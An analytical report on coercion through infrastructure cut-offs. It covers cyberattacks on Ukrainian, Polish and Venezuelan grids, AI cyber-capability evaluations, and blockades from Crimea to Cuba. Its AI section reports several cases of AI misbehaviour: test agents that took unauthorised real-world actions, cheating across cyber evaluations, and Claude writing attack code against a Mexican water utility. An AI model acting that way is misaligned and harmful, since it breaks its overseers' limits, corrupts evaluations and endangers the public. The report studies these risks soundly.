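In April 2022, six weeks into the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian officials said they had stopped another Sandworm attack on high-voltage substations. The security firm ESET helped analyse the attempt, so it is well documented. The officials said the attack would have cut power to about 2 million people, but that is one side's estimate of an outage that did not happen.

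Sandworm caused an outage on 10 October 2022, the day Russia began its nationwide missile campaign against the grid. The security firm Mandiant investigated and published its account a year later, but didn't name the site or say how many people lost power. Missiles were causing blackouts across the country that day, so nobody can say what the intrusion added for most households. By then Sandworm had spent eight years studying Ukraine's grid, but Russia still relied on missiles when it wanted long blackouts.

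### Poland: a destructive attack that customers did not notice

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heat plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data. Investigators found suspicious activity there going back to March, but could not confirm that the same group was behind it.

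CERT Polska did not publish its account of an attack on a second heat plant until August 2026. The plant supplies about 50,000 residents. The attackers began exploring its network on 18 December, and on the morning of the 29th they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff started repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant first blamed a contractor's mistake. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened.

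CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the incident the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. The evidence for the damage is strong, because investigators examined the equipment and the manufacturers confirmed much of what they found. There is less agreement about who did it. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while ESET and the industrial security firm Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, which ESET identified as Sandworm.

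### Caracas: a real blackout with a disputed cause

Parts of Caracas lost power before dawn on 3 January 2026, as American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. At a press conference later, President Trump attributed the outage to "certain expertise", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had contributed to the operation.

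The public evidence does not establish that the United States manipulated the grid's control systems, although Fortune (2026) reported this as fact and ruled out bombs. CyberScoop noted that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack on the grid, and that one widely cited report relied on anonymous sources and offered no forensic evidence.

There are some signs of an intrusion. Experts quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) noted that only areas near the operation went dark and that the lights went out at once, without flickering. Several substations were working again within two hours, which a former US Air Force cyber officer thought was too quick for bombed equipment.

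However, Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of significant damage to at least three substations. SecurityWeek reports another theory, that aircraft dropped a graphite bomb, which short-circuits electrical equipment. Such a bomb can disable equipment without destroying it, so it might also explain a sudden local blackout and a fairly quick recovery. The Americans could have used both methods at different substations.

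In 2019 a blackout hit at least 18 Venezuelan states, and Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack. Most experts blamed neglect and a fire that destroyed transmission lines, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*.

Even if hackers did cause the blackout in Caracas, it supported brute force, in Schelling's sense, rather than coercion. Soldiers flew in and took Maduro. The blackout only had to last as long as the raid, which did not require the city's residents to do anything.

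### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer's trilemma is an attempt to explain why cyberattacks usually achieve less than people expect. He argues that improving an operation's speed, its intensity or the attacker's control tends to make the other two worse. Speed is the time from starting work to causing an effect. Intensity depends on how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of interfering with it.

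This happens because the attacker is secretly using equipment that someone else designed and owns, and can lose access as soon as the owner notices. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the equipment and makes more mistakes. To affect more sites, the attacker must break into more networks, and any of their owners may discover the intrusion. Controlling the effects carefully takes longer study and usually means fewer targets. The operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, discovered in 2010, was precise and destructive but took about five years to develop.

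Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, including the first two grid attacks. Only NotPetya, which destroyed data on a huge number of computers in June 2017, measurably harmed Ukraine's economy. It took just six months to prepare, but it spread far beyond its targets because the attackers had given up control to gain scale.

The grid attacks of 2015 and 2016 also fit the theory, since both were slow and ambitious and staff quickly reversed them, but they support it less than they appear to. Maschmeyer counts the 31 months for the second attack from the same starting point as the first, so the group needed only 12 more months after the first. In 2022 it seems to have gone from intrusion to outage in about four months. Attackers evidently get faster with practice, but the size of the 2022 outage is unknown, so nobody can say whether they gave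 up intensity for speed.

In Poland the attackers reached many sites at once but did little harm at most of them. They needed only 11 days inside the second heat plant, although they got there through a wind farm's network they had already broken into. They stopped a turbine but could not keep the staff from repairing the controls. If they also caused the suspicious activity at the large plant in March, they prepared there for nine months before their attack was blocked.

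The Caracas blackout would be the most impressive case if an intrusion caused it, because the attackers would have cut power to chosen districts at a chosen hour. That would still fit the trilemma if they had prepared for years.

Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trilemma applies wherever an operation depends on secret exploitation, and that cyberattacks therefore become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. According to a Lawfare review, he goes further in his later book, arguing that cyberattacks are often less effective than older forms of subversion, such as planting spies, and sometimes more likely to escalate a conflict.

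A government can partly get around the urgency problem by breaking into networks years before it needs them. It then has to stay hidden while the operator replaces equipment, changes passwords and hires new security staff, and it cannot be sure that its access will work when needed.

Cyberattacks are hard to use for coercion because they depend on secrecy. If an attacker tells a government which utility it has broken into, the operator has reason to search for the intruder and lock it out. If the attacker keeps the threat vague, the target may not believe it. The target also cannot concede if it does not know who attacked it or mistakes the attack for a contractor's error. An intrusion is therefore better suited to disabling a target for a few hours at a chosen moment, such as during a raid or a political crisis, than to punishing a population until it gives in.

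### What AI speeds up

AI seems most likely to help attackers prepare faster. In Ukraine, the attackers spent 19 months preparing, 14 of them learning how the equipment worked once they had access to it. Lack of know-how remains the main barrier to wrecking industrial plants, as the title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) suggests, and AI models are good at explaining unfamiliar technical systems. If a model had cut those 14 months to one, the first attack would have taken six months to prepare, though the power would presumably still have come back within six hours.

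AI could also increase the intensity of attacks, because attackers can use copies of a model to study many utilities at once. More intrusions would still mean more chances of discovery, but an attacker who can prepare each one with little effort can accept losing some.

Control is harder for AI to improve because attackers usually cannot practise on the real equipment, and a better model does not stop an engineer from disconnecting a computer and operating a breaker by hand. AI agents can also act beyond their operators' control. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

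### How well AI does in simulated attacks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two models released after that, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the institute no longer had tasks long enough to find its limit.

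Each of those tasks tests a narrow skill, but AISI also has two exercises in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One is a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

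In April, Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that exercise, so the failure revealed little about its ability with industrial equipment. A newer version tested by May completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10.

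Real utilities should be harder to attack than the simulated networks, which have no one defending them and which the model can access from the start. Setting off alarms in the simulations carries no penalty, but a failed attempt on a real utility could alert the staff and end the operation. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' abilities.

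A 30% success rate is still worrying, because someone who tried the same attack on ten equally undefended waterworks could expect to succeed at about three. The scores may also understate what models can do, because AISI limits how much computing they can use and expects they would do better with more.

Models have also improved since May. Anthropic said the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released.

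Companies can restrict access to their best models, but this delays wider access to similar capabilities only for a limited time. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap also held for attacks on industrial systems, models as good as the one that completed Cooling Tower in May would have become freely available between September and December 2026.

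### An AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility

The clearest real case so far is in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*. Dragos examined the intrusion at the utility. Help Net Security reports that Claude wrote all of the attacker's main software for use inside the network, about 17,000 lines, and revised it as the attack went on.

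The attacker had been looking for data to steal and became interested in the utility's industrial controls only after learning that the network was connected to them. Claude identified that connection as an especially valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to break through, but it failed because the utility's passwords were strong enough. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw any of the control systems, and the attacker never controlled the water supply.

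The incident suggests that AI may lead more people to try to attack utilities, since it helped someone who had no apparent plan to target the water system find a possible way in and try it. Ordinary precautions stopped the attempt, but models have improved considerably since February and may give the next attacker better help.

### Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI had several models examine its live systems, and they found critical flaws that it had not known about and has since fixed. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that departments in a British government trial fixed every critical flaw that AI found. People still had to check the findings, decide which were urgent and manage the repairs.

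Utilities are likely to be slower to update their software. A government department can often do it overnight, but a waterworks may have to stop a pump or wait for scheduled maintenance, then test that the new software works with decades-old equipment, some of it made by companies that no longer exist. At the Polish wind and solar farms, some equipment had a protective feature that nobody had switched on. Better detection would not have helped the Ukrainian companies that found intruders months before the 2015 blackout and did nothing.

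Finding flaws in old equipment faster probably helps attackers more than operators at first. An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while the operator may need months to remove it everywhere. Operators can reduce the risk sooner by keeping industrial controls off other networks and watching for intruders. At the large Polish heat plant, for example, security software blocked an attack by intruders who had already gained wide access.

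Research on using AI to defend industrial systems is at an earlier stage. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) announced Stormbreaker, a simulated environment for testing how AI models behave in power and control systems.

### Working by hand

Manual operation has been the most reliable defence so far. It ended both of the early Ukrainian blackouts, and it works even when the operator doesn't know how the intruder got in. It requires equipment that can be run without the computers, and enough people who know how to run it. Staff also have to notice that something is wrong, which might take longer if the cause were an AI they trusted to run the utility.

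A larger attack could overwhelm the available crews. Suppose a company has 30 crews, and each needs two hours to reach and restore a substation. If an attacker disconnects 30 substations, the crews can restore them all in two hours, but restoring 300 would take 20 hours. AI could make attacks of that size easier to prepare. Utilities that have replaced field staff with remote control would recover more slowly.

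Even then, the outage would probably last about a day rather than months, provided the equipment survived. Engineers restored power about 17 hours after the Iberian blackout, though they did not have to deal with intruders in their computers.

Lasting damage, especially to large transformers, would be much more serious. Sandworm tried to cause it in 2016 and failed. AISI's published scores do not show whether current models could do better against real equipment. For anyone outside a few governments and companies, this is probably the most important unknown about AI and the grid.

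Without such damage, an attacker has to keep breaking in. At six hours per outage, Sandworm would have needed 120 successful attacks in a row to keep the same 230,000 Ukrainians without power for 30 days, against staff who knew it was there and could disconnect their computers.

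## Cutting off water, fuel and transport

A sender that stops fuel, food or water from arriving has to wait for the shortage, because people live off what they have in store. A simple sum gives the length of the wait:

Days until shortage = stock ÷ (daily use − supply still arriving)

Suppose a town has 300 units of fuel in storage, uses 20 a day and still receives 5 a day. Its stock falls by 15 a day and lasts 20 days. If rationing halves use to 10 a day, the stock falls by only 5 a day and lasts 60 days, three times as long. If people panic and buy 40 a day, it runs out in less than nine days. If the town can get by on the 5 units still arriving, it never runs out, so even small deliveries through a blockade can matter a great deal.

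In five recent cases the wait ranged from a few weeks to six years.

| Case | Demand | Who kept supplies out | Time until serious shortage | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crimea, 2014–22 | None open to negotiation | Ukraine, with a dam on its own territory | Months for farms, six years for households | Russia captured the dam and blew it up |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–23 | Accept Azerbaijani rule | Protesters, then armed guards | Five weeks to rationing, eight months to hunger | Azerbaijan attacked and the population fled |
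| Tigray, 2020–22 | Disarm and accept federal authority | Ethiopian, Eritrean and Amhara forces | Seven months to famine conditions | Tigray's leaders agreed to disarm after losing ground |
| Bamako, from 2025 | End limits on rural fuel sales | Fighters ambushing tankers | Under eight weeks | Armed convoys restored the city's supply |
| Cuba, from 2026 | Economic and political change | US sanctions and Coast Guard ships | About four months | Some economic reform, same government |

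### Crimea's canal

The North Crimean Canal carried water from the Dnipro river to Crimea. After Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, Ukraine blocked the canal with a temporary dam in the neighbouring Kherson region, according to UA-Energy. The dam stood on land Ukraine governed, so Ukraine could keep the water off without having anyone in Crimea.

The canal had supplied up to 85% of Crimea's fresh water, most of it to farms. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *What is going on with Crimea’s water supply* (2023) puts the farms' share at up to 80% and reports that farmland shrank from 450,000 hectares to 15,000, presumably counting only irrigated land. Farmers stopped growing rice and other crops that need a lot of water.

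Households had water for much longer because they could draw on reservoirs that rain and rivers refill. Rainfall in 2015 was 20% above normal, which prevented an early collapse, according to the University of Turku's *Fresh water of the Crimean Peninsula*. In 2020 rainfall was only 70% of normal. That August the reservoirs held about 75 million cubic metres, down from 164 million a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Unprecedented drought hits Russian-occupied Crimea*. At that rate of loss, the rest would have lasted about ten months.

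The authorities rationed water in the capital, Simferopol, to six hours a day, according to PISM's *Water Shortages in Occupied Crimea*. Then rainfall in 2021 reached 130% of normal and the reservoirs refilled. Ukraine kept the canal closed throughout, but when people in the cities felt the effects depended on the weather.

Ukraine never offered to reopen the canal in return for a specific concession. GZERO Media's *Crimea river* describes Ukraine's reasoning as a refusal to water a garden that Russia had stolen. In 2020 Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, said that restarting the supply was "not the subject of any kind of negotiations", according to Radio Free's *Inside Crimea’s slow burn water crisis* (2020). Ukraine was making the occupation more expensive rather than coercing Russia, because no concession short of leaving Crimea would have restored the water.

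Russia considered bringing water by lorry, desalinating seawater and drilling under the Sea of Azov. Michigan Public (2022) reports that Russia spent billions of roubles and nothing worked. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its troops captured the Kherson region and blew up the dam. Michigan Public quotes the view that water was "an additional factor" in the war, though Russia's aims went far beyond the canal.

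### The road to Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh was a mountain region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, with around 100,000 ethnic Armenian residents and its own unrecognised government. After a war in 2020, only the road through the Lachin corridor connected it to Armenia. About 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were supposed to keep the corridor open.

On 12 December 2022 Azerbaijanis who called themselves environmental activists set up camp on the road, saying they wanted to stop illegal mining. They left in late April 2023, after Azerbaijan had opened an armed checkpoint further along. The peacekeepers did not remove the camp or the checkpoint.

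Gas and most of the region's electricity also came from Armenia, through a pipeline and a power line that crossed Azerbaijani-held land. The gas stopped and restarted several times that winter. When the power line failed in January, Azerbaijan did not let crews in to repair it. Neither cut-off required a crowd, but to close the road Azerbaijan needed a camp staffed day and night for more than four months, and then armed guards.

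For the first six months, the peacekeepers and the Red Cross brought in some food and medicine. Local authorities issued ration coupons in January, and stocks held out. On 15 June Azerbaijan stopped nearly all these deliveries. By August people in Stepanakert, the main town, were queuing overnight for bread. Farms outside the town had vegetables, but there was hardly any fuel to bring them in.

Azerbaijan wanted the local government to dissolve itself and the residents to accept Azerbaijani rule. It offered to send food by another road, from its own town of Aghdam. Local leaders saw the offer as a step towards surrender and refused it for most of the summer.

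The Karabakh Armenians had still not given in after nine months of blockade. On 19 September Azerbaijan attacked, and within about 24 hours they agreed to disband their forces. More than 100,000 people fled to Armenia over the following days. The blockade probably weakened the defenders, since they were short of fuel too, but they surrendered only after the assault.

### Tigray

When war broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and the ruling party of Tigray, a northern region of about six million people, the government cut off the region's phones, internet, banks and electricity. It restored some services in places its troops captured. In June 2021 Tigrayan forces retook the regional capital, Mekelle, federal troops withdrew, and the services went off again.

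Most services in Tigray stayed off for about 17 months, although the government had no soldiers in most of the region. It didn't need soldiers there because it ran the national phone company, the central bank and the grid from Addis Ababa. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to maintaining a cut-off without ground forces.

Keeping food out of Tigray took ground forces. Federal troops and their allies from the Amhara region and Eritrea held the land around it, which left aid convoys with one usable road, through the Afar region to the east. The UN said Tigray needed about 100 lorries of aid a day. In the second half of 2021 little more than a tenth of that arrived, and from mid-December to the end of March 2022 none came by road. The government denied blocking aid and blamed fighting in Afar.

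Tigray's main stock of food was its harvest, which soldiers had looted and burned in the first months of the war. By June 2021 about 350,000 people were living in famine conditions. Rationing could not stretch food as it can petrol, because people were already eating close to the minimum.

On 2 November 2022 Tigray's leaders agreed to disarm, and the government promised to restore services. Hunger and the lack of medicine must have affected the leaders' decision, but the siege alone does not explain it, because Ethiopian and Eritrean troops had also captured several of the region's main towns in the preceding weeks. Estimates of civilian deaths in the war reach several hundred thousand, many of them from hunger and untreated illness.

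### Bamako: ambushes against convoys

Mali has no coast and imports 95% of its fuel by road. On 3 September 2025 JNIM, an armed group affiliated with al-Qaeda, announced a fuel blockade. JNIM described the blockade as retaliation for government limits on fuel sales in rural areas, though it also wants to replace the military government. Its fighters burned tankers on the highways from Senegal, Ivory Coast and Guinea. By late October long queues for petrol had formed in the capital, Bamako, and the government closed schools and universities for two weeks.

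JNIM destroyed more than 300 tankers in the first ten months (Rakgomo, 2026, *Inside the Sahel war economy*). About 5,400 tankers reached Bamako in two months in autumn 2026, or roughly 90 a day (Kossonou, *Mali : afflux massif de près de 5 400 camions-citernes à Bamako*). Ten months of attacks therefore destroyed about as many tankers as now arrive every three or four days. Fear among drivers and haulage firms probably contributed more to the early shortage than the loss of the burned fuel did.

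The government responded with military escorts. allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) reports that a Russian state-backed force now guards the convoys and that Mali pays for it with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. More than 900 tankers arrived in one convoy on 14 September 2026. Hassane Sissoko, in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), sees its size as a sign of how dangerous the roads still are. At 90 tankers a day, the convoy carried about ten days' supply, so the city needs enough storage to last until the next one.

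JNIM renewed the pressure on 25 April 2026, attacking several towns alongside Tuareg separatists and killing the defence minister, Sadio Camara. Five days later it blockaded the capital's western routes, trapping hundreds of people on the road from Kita, according to allAfrica (2026). But in September, Radio France Internationale reported on allAfrica that fuel and electricity were available in Bamako, while supply remained erratic elsewhere.

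Ambushes can close a road for a while with few resources. JNIM needs fighters only where and when it chooses to attack, while the government has to protect every convoy for the whole journey. But once the government was willing to commit the resources for escorts, most of the fuel got through.

### Cuba: a forecast of three weeks

The United States began cutting off Cuba's oil in January 2026, when it had no ground forces in the country outside its base at Guantánamo Bay. Cuba produces about 40,000 barrels a day and uses 90,000 to 110,000, according to Bernama's *Cuba Is Out of Fuel Oil and Diesel, Energy Minister Says* (2026). Venezuela, its largest supplier, sent 26,500 barrels a day in 2025, about a third of Cuba's needs according to SweetCrude Reports. Those shipments stopped after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro. President Trump then threatened tariffs on any country that sold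 Cuba oil, and Mexico's shipments stopped too.

*Cuban economy is three weeks from collapse without new oil supplies* (Aris, 2026), published on 29 January, based its estimate on figures from Kpler, a firm that tracks oil cargoes. Kpler counted roughly 460,000 barrels in storage at the start of the year, plus one Mexican cargo of 84,900 (Charter 97, 2026). At Cuba's 2025 import rate of 37,000 barrels a day, the combined 544,900 barrels would have lasted about 15 days.

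Cuba's energy minister announced that diesel and fuel oil had run out on 13 May, 104 days after that forecast. Supplies lasted longer than predicted partly because a Russian tanker delivered nearly 100,000 tonnes of crude, or about 730,000 barrels, in March. Together with the January stock, this made around 1.27 million barrels over 132 days, or 9,700 a day, about a quarter of the 2025 import rate. Rationing, mostly through blackouts, accounted for the rest of the extra time.

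This calculation is rough, because crude oil is not diesel and Cuba may have had stocks that Kpler could not see. An expert quoted in *US oil blockade* said nobody really knew how long the remaining oil would last. A sender that plans around a deadline also has to guess how long the target's supplies will last.

By May, many Havana neighbourhoods had no electricity for 20 to 22 hours a day, according to *Cuba has run out of diesel and fuel oil* (Reuters, 2026). *Cuba's power grid 'critical' as US blocks fuel shipments* (Rahn, 2026) describes protests in the dark streets. By mid-July, the country had had five nationwide blackouts that year, three of them in one week, according to *Cuba sufre su tercer apagón nacional en una semana* (Misson, 2026). Cuba's power stations were already old and unreliable, so the blockade was not the only cause of the outages.

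The United States also deliberately left a gap in the blockade. MarineLink's *US Fuel Exports to Cuba Spur Chaotic Black Market* (2026) reports that American firms may export fuel to private Cuban businesses, and that some of it ends up on the black market, where petrol sells for $38 a gallon. People who can afford it run generators and water pumps at home. The exemption works a little like an internet whitelist, in that the United States keeps private businesses supplied while state hospitals, schools and buses go without.

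At first, the cutoff relied mainly on sanctions and threats, which persuaded tanker owners not to sail. Smaller shipments then took more effort to stop. *US Coast Guard Says It Intercepted Ship Carrying Fuel To Cuba* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early September a Coast Guard team boarded the *Grace*, a 300-foot container ship carrying fuel. *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (CBS News, 2026) reports 90 intercepted shipments of biodiesel, worth an average of only about $33,000 each. After the Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the tariffs, the government relied on new sanctions, and in November it sanctioned five Cuban-flagged vessels (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Cuba’s Oil Tanker Fleet in New Sanctions Crackdown*).

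The United States was less clear about what it wanted in return. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* (2026) describes a general aim of political and economic liberalisation, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel, and quotes experts who found the goals unclear. *Trump Proposes Fuel Aid to Cuba with a Major Condition* (Jimenez, 2026) reports that the State Department later made a more precise offer of fuel if Cuba privatised its energy sector, and that Cuba refused.

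In June the leaders of Cuba's Communist Party held an extraordinary meeting to approve an economic opening (Rey Maté (2026), in *La cúpula de Cuba se reúne de forma extraordinaria para aprobar medidas*), and parliament then passed 176 measures. In the opinion article *The Web Tightened, and Havana Blinked*, Childress (2026) treats this as a victory for American pressure. The timing supports that view, but a government with no fuel also had its own reasons to let private firms import and sell goods.

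The reforms did not bring the political change the United States sought. In October, Cuba's top diplomat in Washington said that formal negotiations had not begun (The Jerusalem Post, *Cuba denies formal US negotiations as Donald Trump tightens pressure on Havana*). Cuba's government was still firmly in power in November (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo*). On 4 December, Trump said that Cuba's leaders wanted a deal and that the country would soon be free (Bickerton, 2026, *Trump Says Cuba Will ‘Soon’ Be Free*).

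### Why roads take more people than valves

A canal, pipeline or power line follows a fixed route. Whoever owns a point along it can close it with a few staff who follow orders. The people at the other end cannot get the water or gas by another route, so they need a new source, which can take years to build. A coercing state can also stop a city's water by cutting off its electricity, as Russia did in Kyiv.

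Road freight travels in many separate vehicles, and their drivers can take another route, go at night or pay a bribe. As the shortage pushes up prices, smuggling pays better. A sender that wants a tight blockade has to watch every usable road around the clock. If it wants to let ambulances or food through, it also needs people to stop and search vehicles.

Geography can reduce the number of supply routes that have to be closed. Azerbaijan had only one road to close. Cuba is an island, so its imported fuel arrives by tanker, and tanker owners have bank accounts and insurance that they could lose.

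A valve is also more vulnerable than a network of roads because it is in one known place, which the target can try to capture. Ukraine needed an army to keep Russia away from the dam, even though keeping the canal shut from day to day took hardly anyone.

### Drones over roads

Drones have already made some roads very hard to use. In Ukraine, both sides use them to hunt vehicles many kilometres behind the front, and Ukraine has hung netting over supply roads to protect drivers. From late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half, but most of the cargo still arrived because ships went round Africa, which took longer and cost more.

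The drones in these cases belonged to armed forces with bases, crews and supplies nearby. Nobody has yet used drones alone to seal off a large region with no troops around it. A drone can set fire to a lorry but cannot inspect cargo under a tarpaulin. Better image recognition might help it distinguish a fuel tanker from a bus, and its operator might learn from delivery records what a lorry is supposed to carry, but checking the actual load still takes a person or a scanner at the roadside.

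Drones can also protect the traffic. Mali's army flies Turkish-made drones against the fighters who attack its convoys. In open country, an ambush party may be easier to spot from the air than a smuggler among ordinary cars, so cheap drones may not help the side imposing the blockade more than the side resisting it.

### Ports, pipelines and dispatch computers

Software increasingly decides which goods move, and this creates points of control that work more like valves. Some of them have already failed or come under attack:

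- In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline after criminals attacked its business computers. The pipeline restarted after five days, but panic buying had emptied thousands of petrol stations.
- In October 2021 a cyberattack disabled the card system for subsidised petrol at about 4,300 stations across Iran. Staff got many pumps working again by switching them to manual sales at the full price.
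- In July 2023 ransomware stopped container handling at Nagoya, Japan's busiest port by cargo volume, for more than two days.

All three disruptions were short, like the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine, and none came with a demand on the population.

An owner is in a stronger position than an intruder because nobody can lock the owner out of its own system. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. When the machines reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, they would not start because someone had locked them remotely, CNN reported. The lock kept the thieves from using the machines but did not return them to the dealer.

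Using such systems to coerce a whole district is still only a possibility. A government or company that ran a region's dispatch software could stop sending lorries to one town and keep supplying the next, without setting up a roadblock. Whoever ran a port's computers could hold back containers for particular buyers. A town cut off this way would start living off its stocks, as in any other blockade.

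How well such a blockade would work depends on whether people can move goods without the software. Today a shopkeeper can ring a wholesaler in the next town and send a driver with a van. Driverless lorries that accept jobs only from a central system would make that harder, especially if the warehouses were automated too. Dispatchers could also disguise the cut-off as a run of delays, at least for a few days, while the town used up stock it would otherwise have rationed.

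## When hardship makes a government or population give in

The hardship a cut-off causes only partly explains why some targets give in and others refuse. Even when a city has run out of fuel, someone has to decide whether to do what the side imposing the cut-off wants. De Gaulle gave way as soon as Truman stopped his supplies, while the Karabakh Armenians refused through nine months of blockade.

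### A condition for yielding

Let c be the cost of each further day of holding out, and T the number of days the target expects the cut-off to last. Holding out then costs c × T. Let K be the cost of conceding, such as lost territory, and q the chance that conceding really ends the cut-off. A target that concedes pays K for certain and may suffer the cut-off anyway, so its expected cost is K + (1 − q) × c × T. This is lower than the cost of holding out only if

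q × c × T > K

Suppose a cut-off would inflict 2 units of hardship per period (c) for 30 periods (T), or 60 in total, and the target values the territory it is asked to give up at 40 (K) on the same scale. If the chance that conceding would spare it this hardship (q) is 0.5, conceding saves it 30 units on average, which is less than 40, so it holds out. If q is 0.8, conceding saves it 48 units on average, so it yields. The threatened hardship is the same in both cases, and the break-even value of q is two-thirds.

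If the same target expects the cut-off to end in 15 days, the total harm from holding out is only 30, and it should refuse even if it trusts the sender completely. This calculation includes only future days, so a government that has already endured three months of winter blackouts may still hold out in February because it expects warmer weather in March.

### Those who suffer and those who decide

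The condition treats the target as one person, but a blackout barely affects a ruler who has a generator. If the daily harm is 2 to residents and 0.2 to the ruler, then at a q of 0.8, conceding would save the ruler less than 5, while K might include losing office or going to prison. The population's hardship then matters to the ruler only if it threatens something he cares about, for example by causing a revolt or turning his own officials against him.

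Germany in the Second World War is an extreme case. VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII* summarises research by the economist Maja Adena and colleagues, who combined records of treason trials with data on the bombing of more than 900 towns. They found that there was more resistance in heavily bombed towns and that fighter pilots performed worse after raids on their home cities. Bombing therefore weakened support for the regime, but Hitler had nothing to gain from surrender, and his government fought on until Allied armies had overrun most of the country.

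Anger can also raise K. A leader might be able to trade away a province quietly in peacetime, but after months of attacks on the capital the same trade looks like treason. In the example above, raising K from 40 to 50 would make the target hold out even when q is 0.8.

If the sender wants ordinary people to each do something, such as go back to work, a household that obeys still has no electricity unless enough other households obey too, so its q is close to zero. If the sender can disconnect households one by one, q can be close to 1. Power companies do this to customers who don't pay their bills. It often works, because the customer knows exactly how much to pay and can expect the company to restore the supply.

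### How often bombing and threats have worked

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), which compares more than 30 air campaigns, Pape rejected bombing civilians as a way to make a government give in. He concluded that when bombing did work, it did so by showing a government that its military plan could not succeed. He argued that American bombing of North Vietnam failed between 1965 and 1968 because the guerrilla war in the South needed few supplies. It worked better in 1972, when the North was attacking with tanks and artillery that used a lot of fuel and ammunition.

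These conclusions depend on deciding which kind of pressure worked, and that is often unclear. By August 1945 American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities and dropped two atomic bombs, the US Navy had cut off its imports, and the Soviet Union had attacked its army in Manchuria. Pape attributes the surrender mainly to the blockade and the Soviet attack, which ruined Japan's plan for defending its home islands. If the atomic bombs were the main cause instead, Japan's surrender is the greatest success of coercion by punishment.

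In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Horowitz and Reiter (2001) tested similar claims statistically on attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but neither the vulnerability of its civilians nor whether it was a democracy made a difference. Demands for a change of leadership were less likely to succeed, as one would expect if K includes the leader's job.

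Two other datasets cover threats and cyberattacks. The political scientist Todd Sechser collected cases in which one state threatened another with military force unless it changed its behaviour. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness counted cyber operations between rival states and how many of them produced a concession.

| Dataset | Cases | Years | Success rate |
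| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Reiter | 53 attempts to coerce with air power | 1917–1999 | 36% |
| Sechser | 210 threats of military force | 1918–2001 | About 41% |
| Valeriano, Jensen and Maness | 192 cyber operations | 2000–2014 | About 6% |

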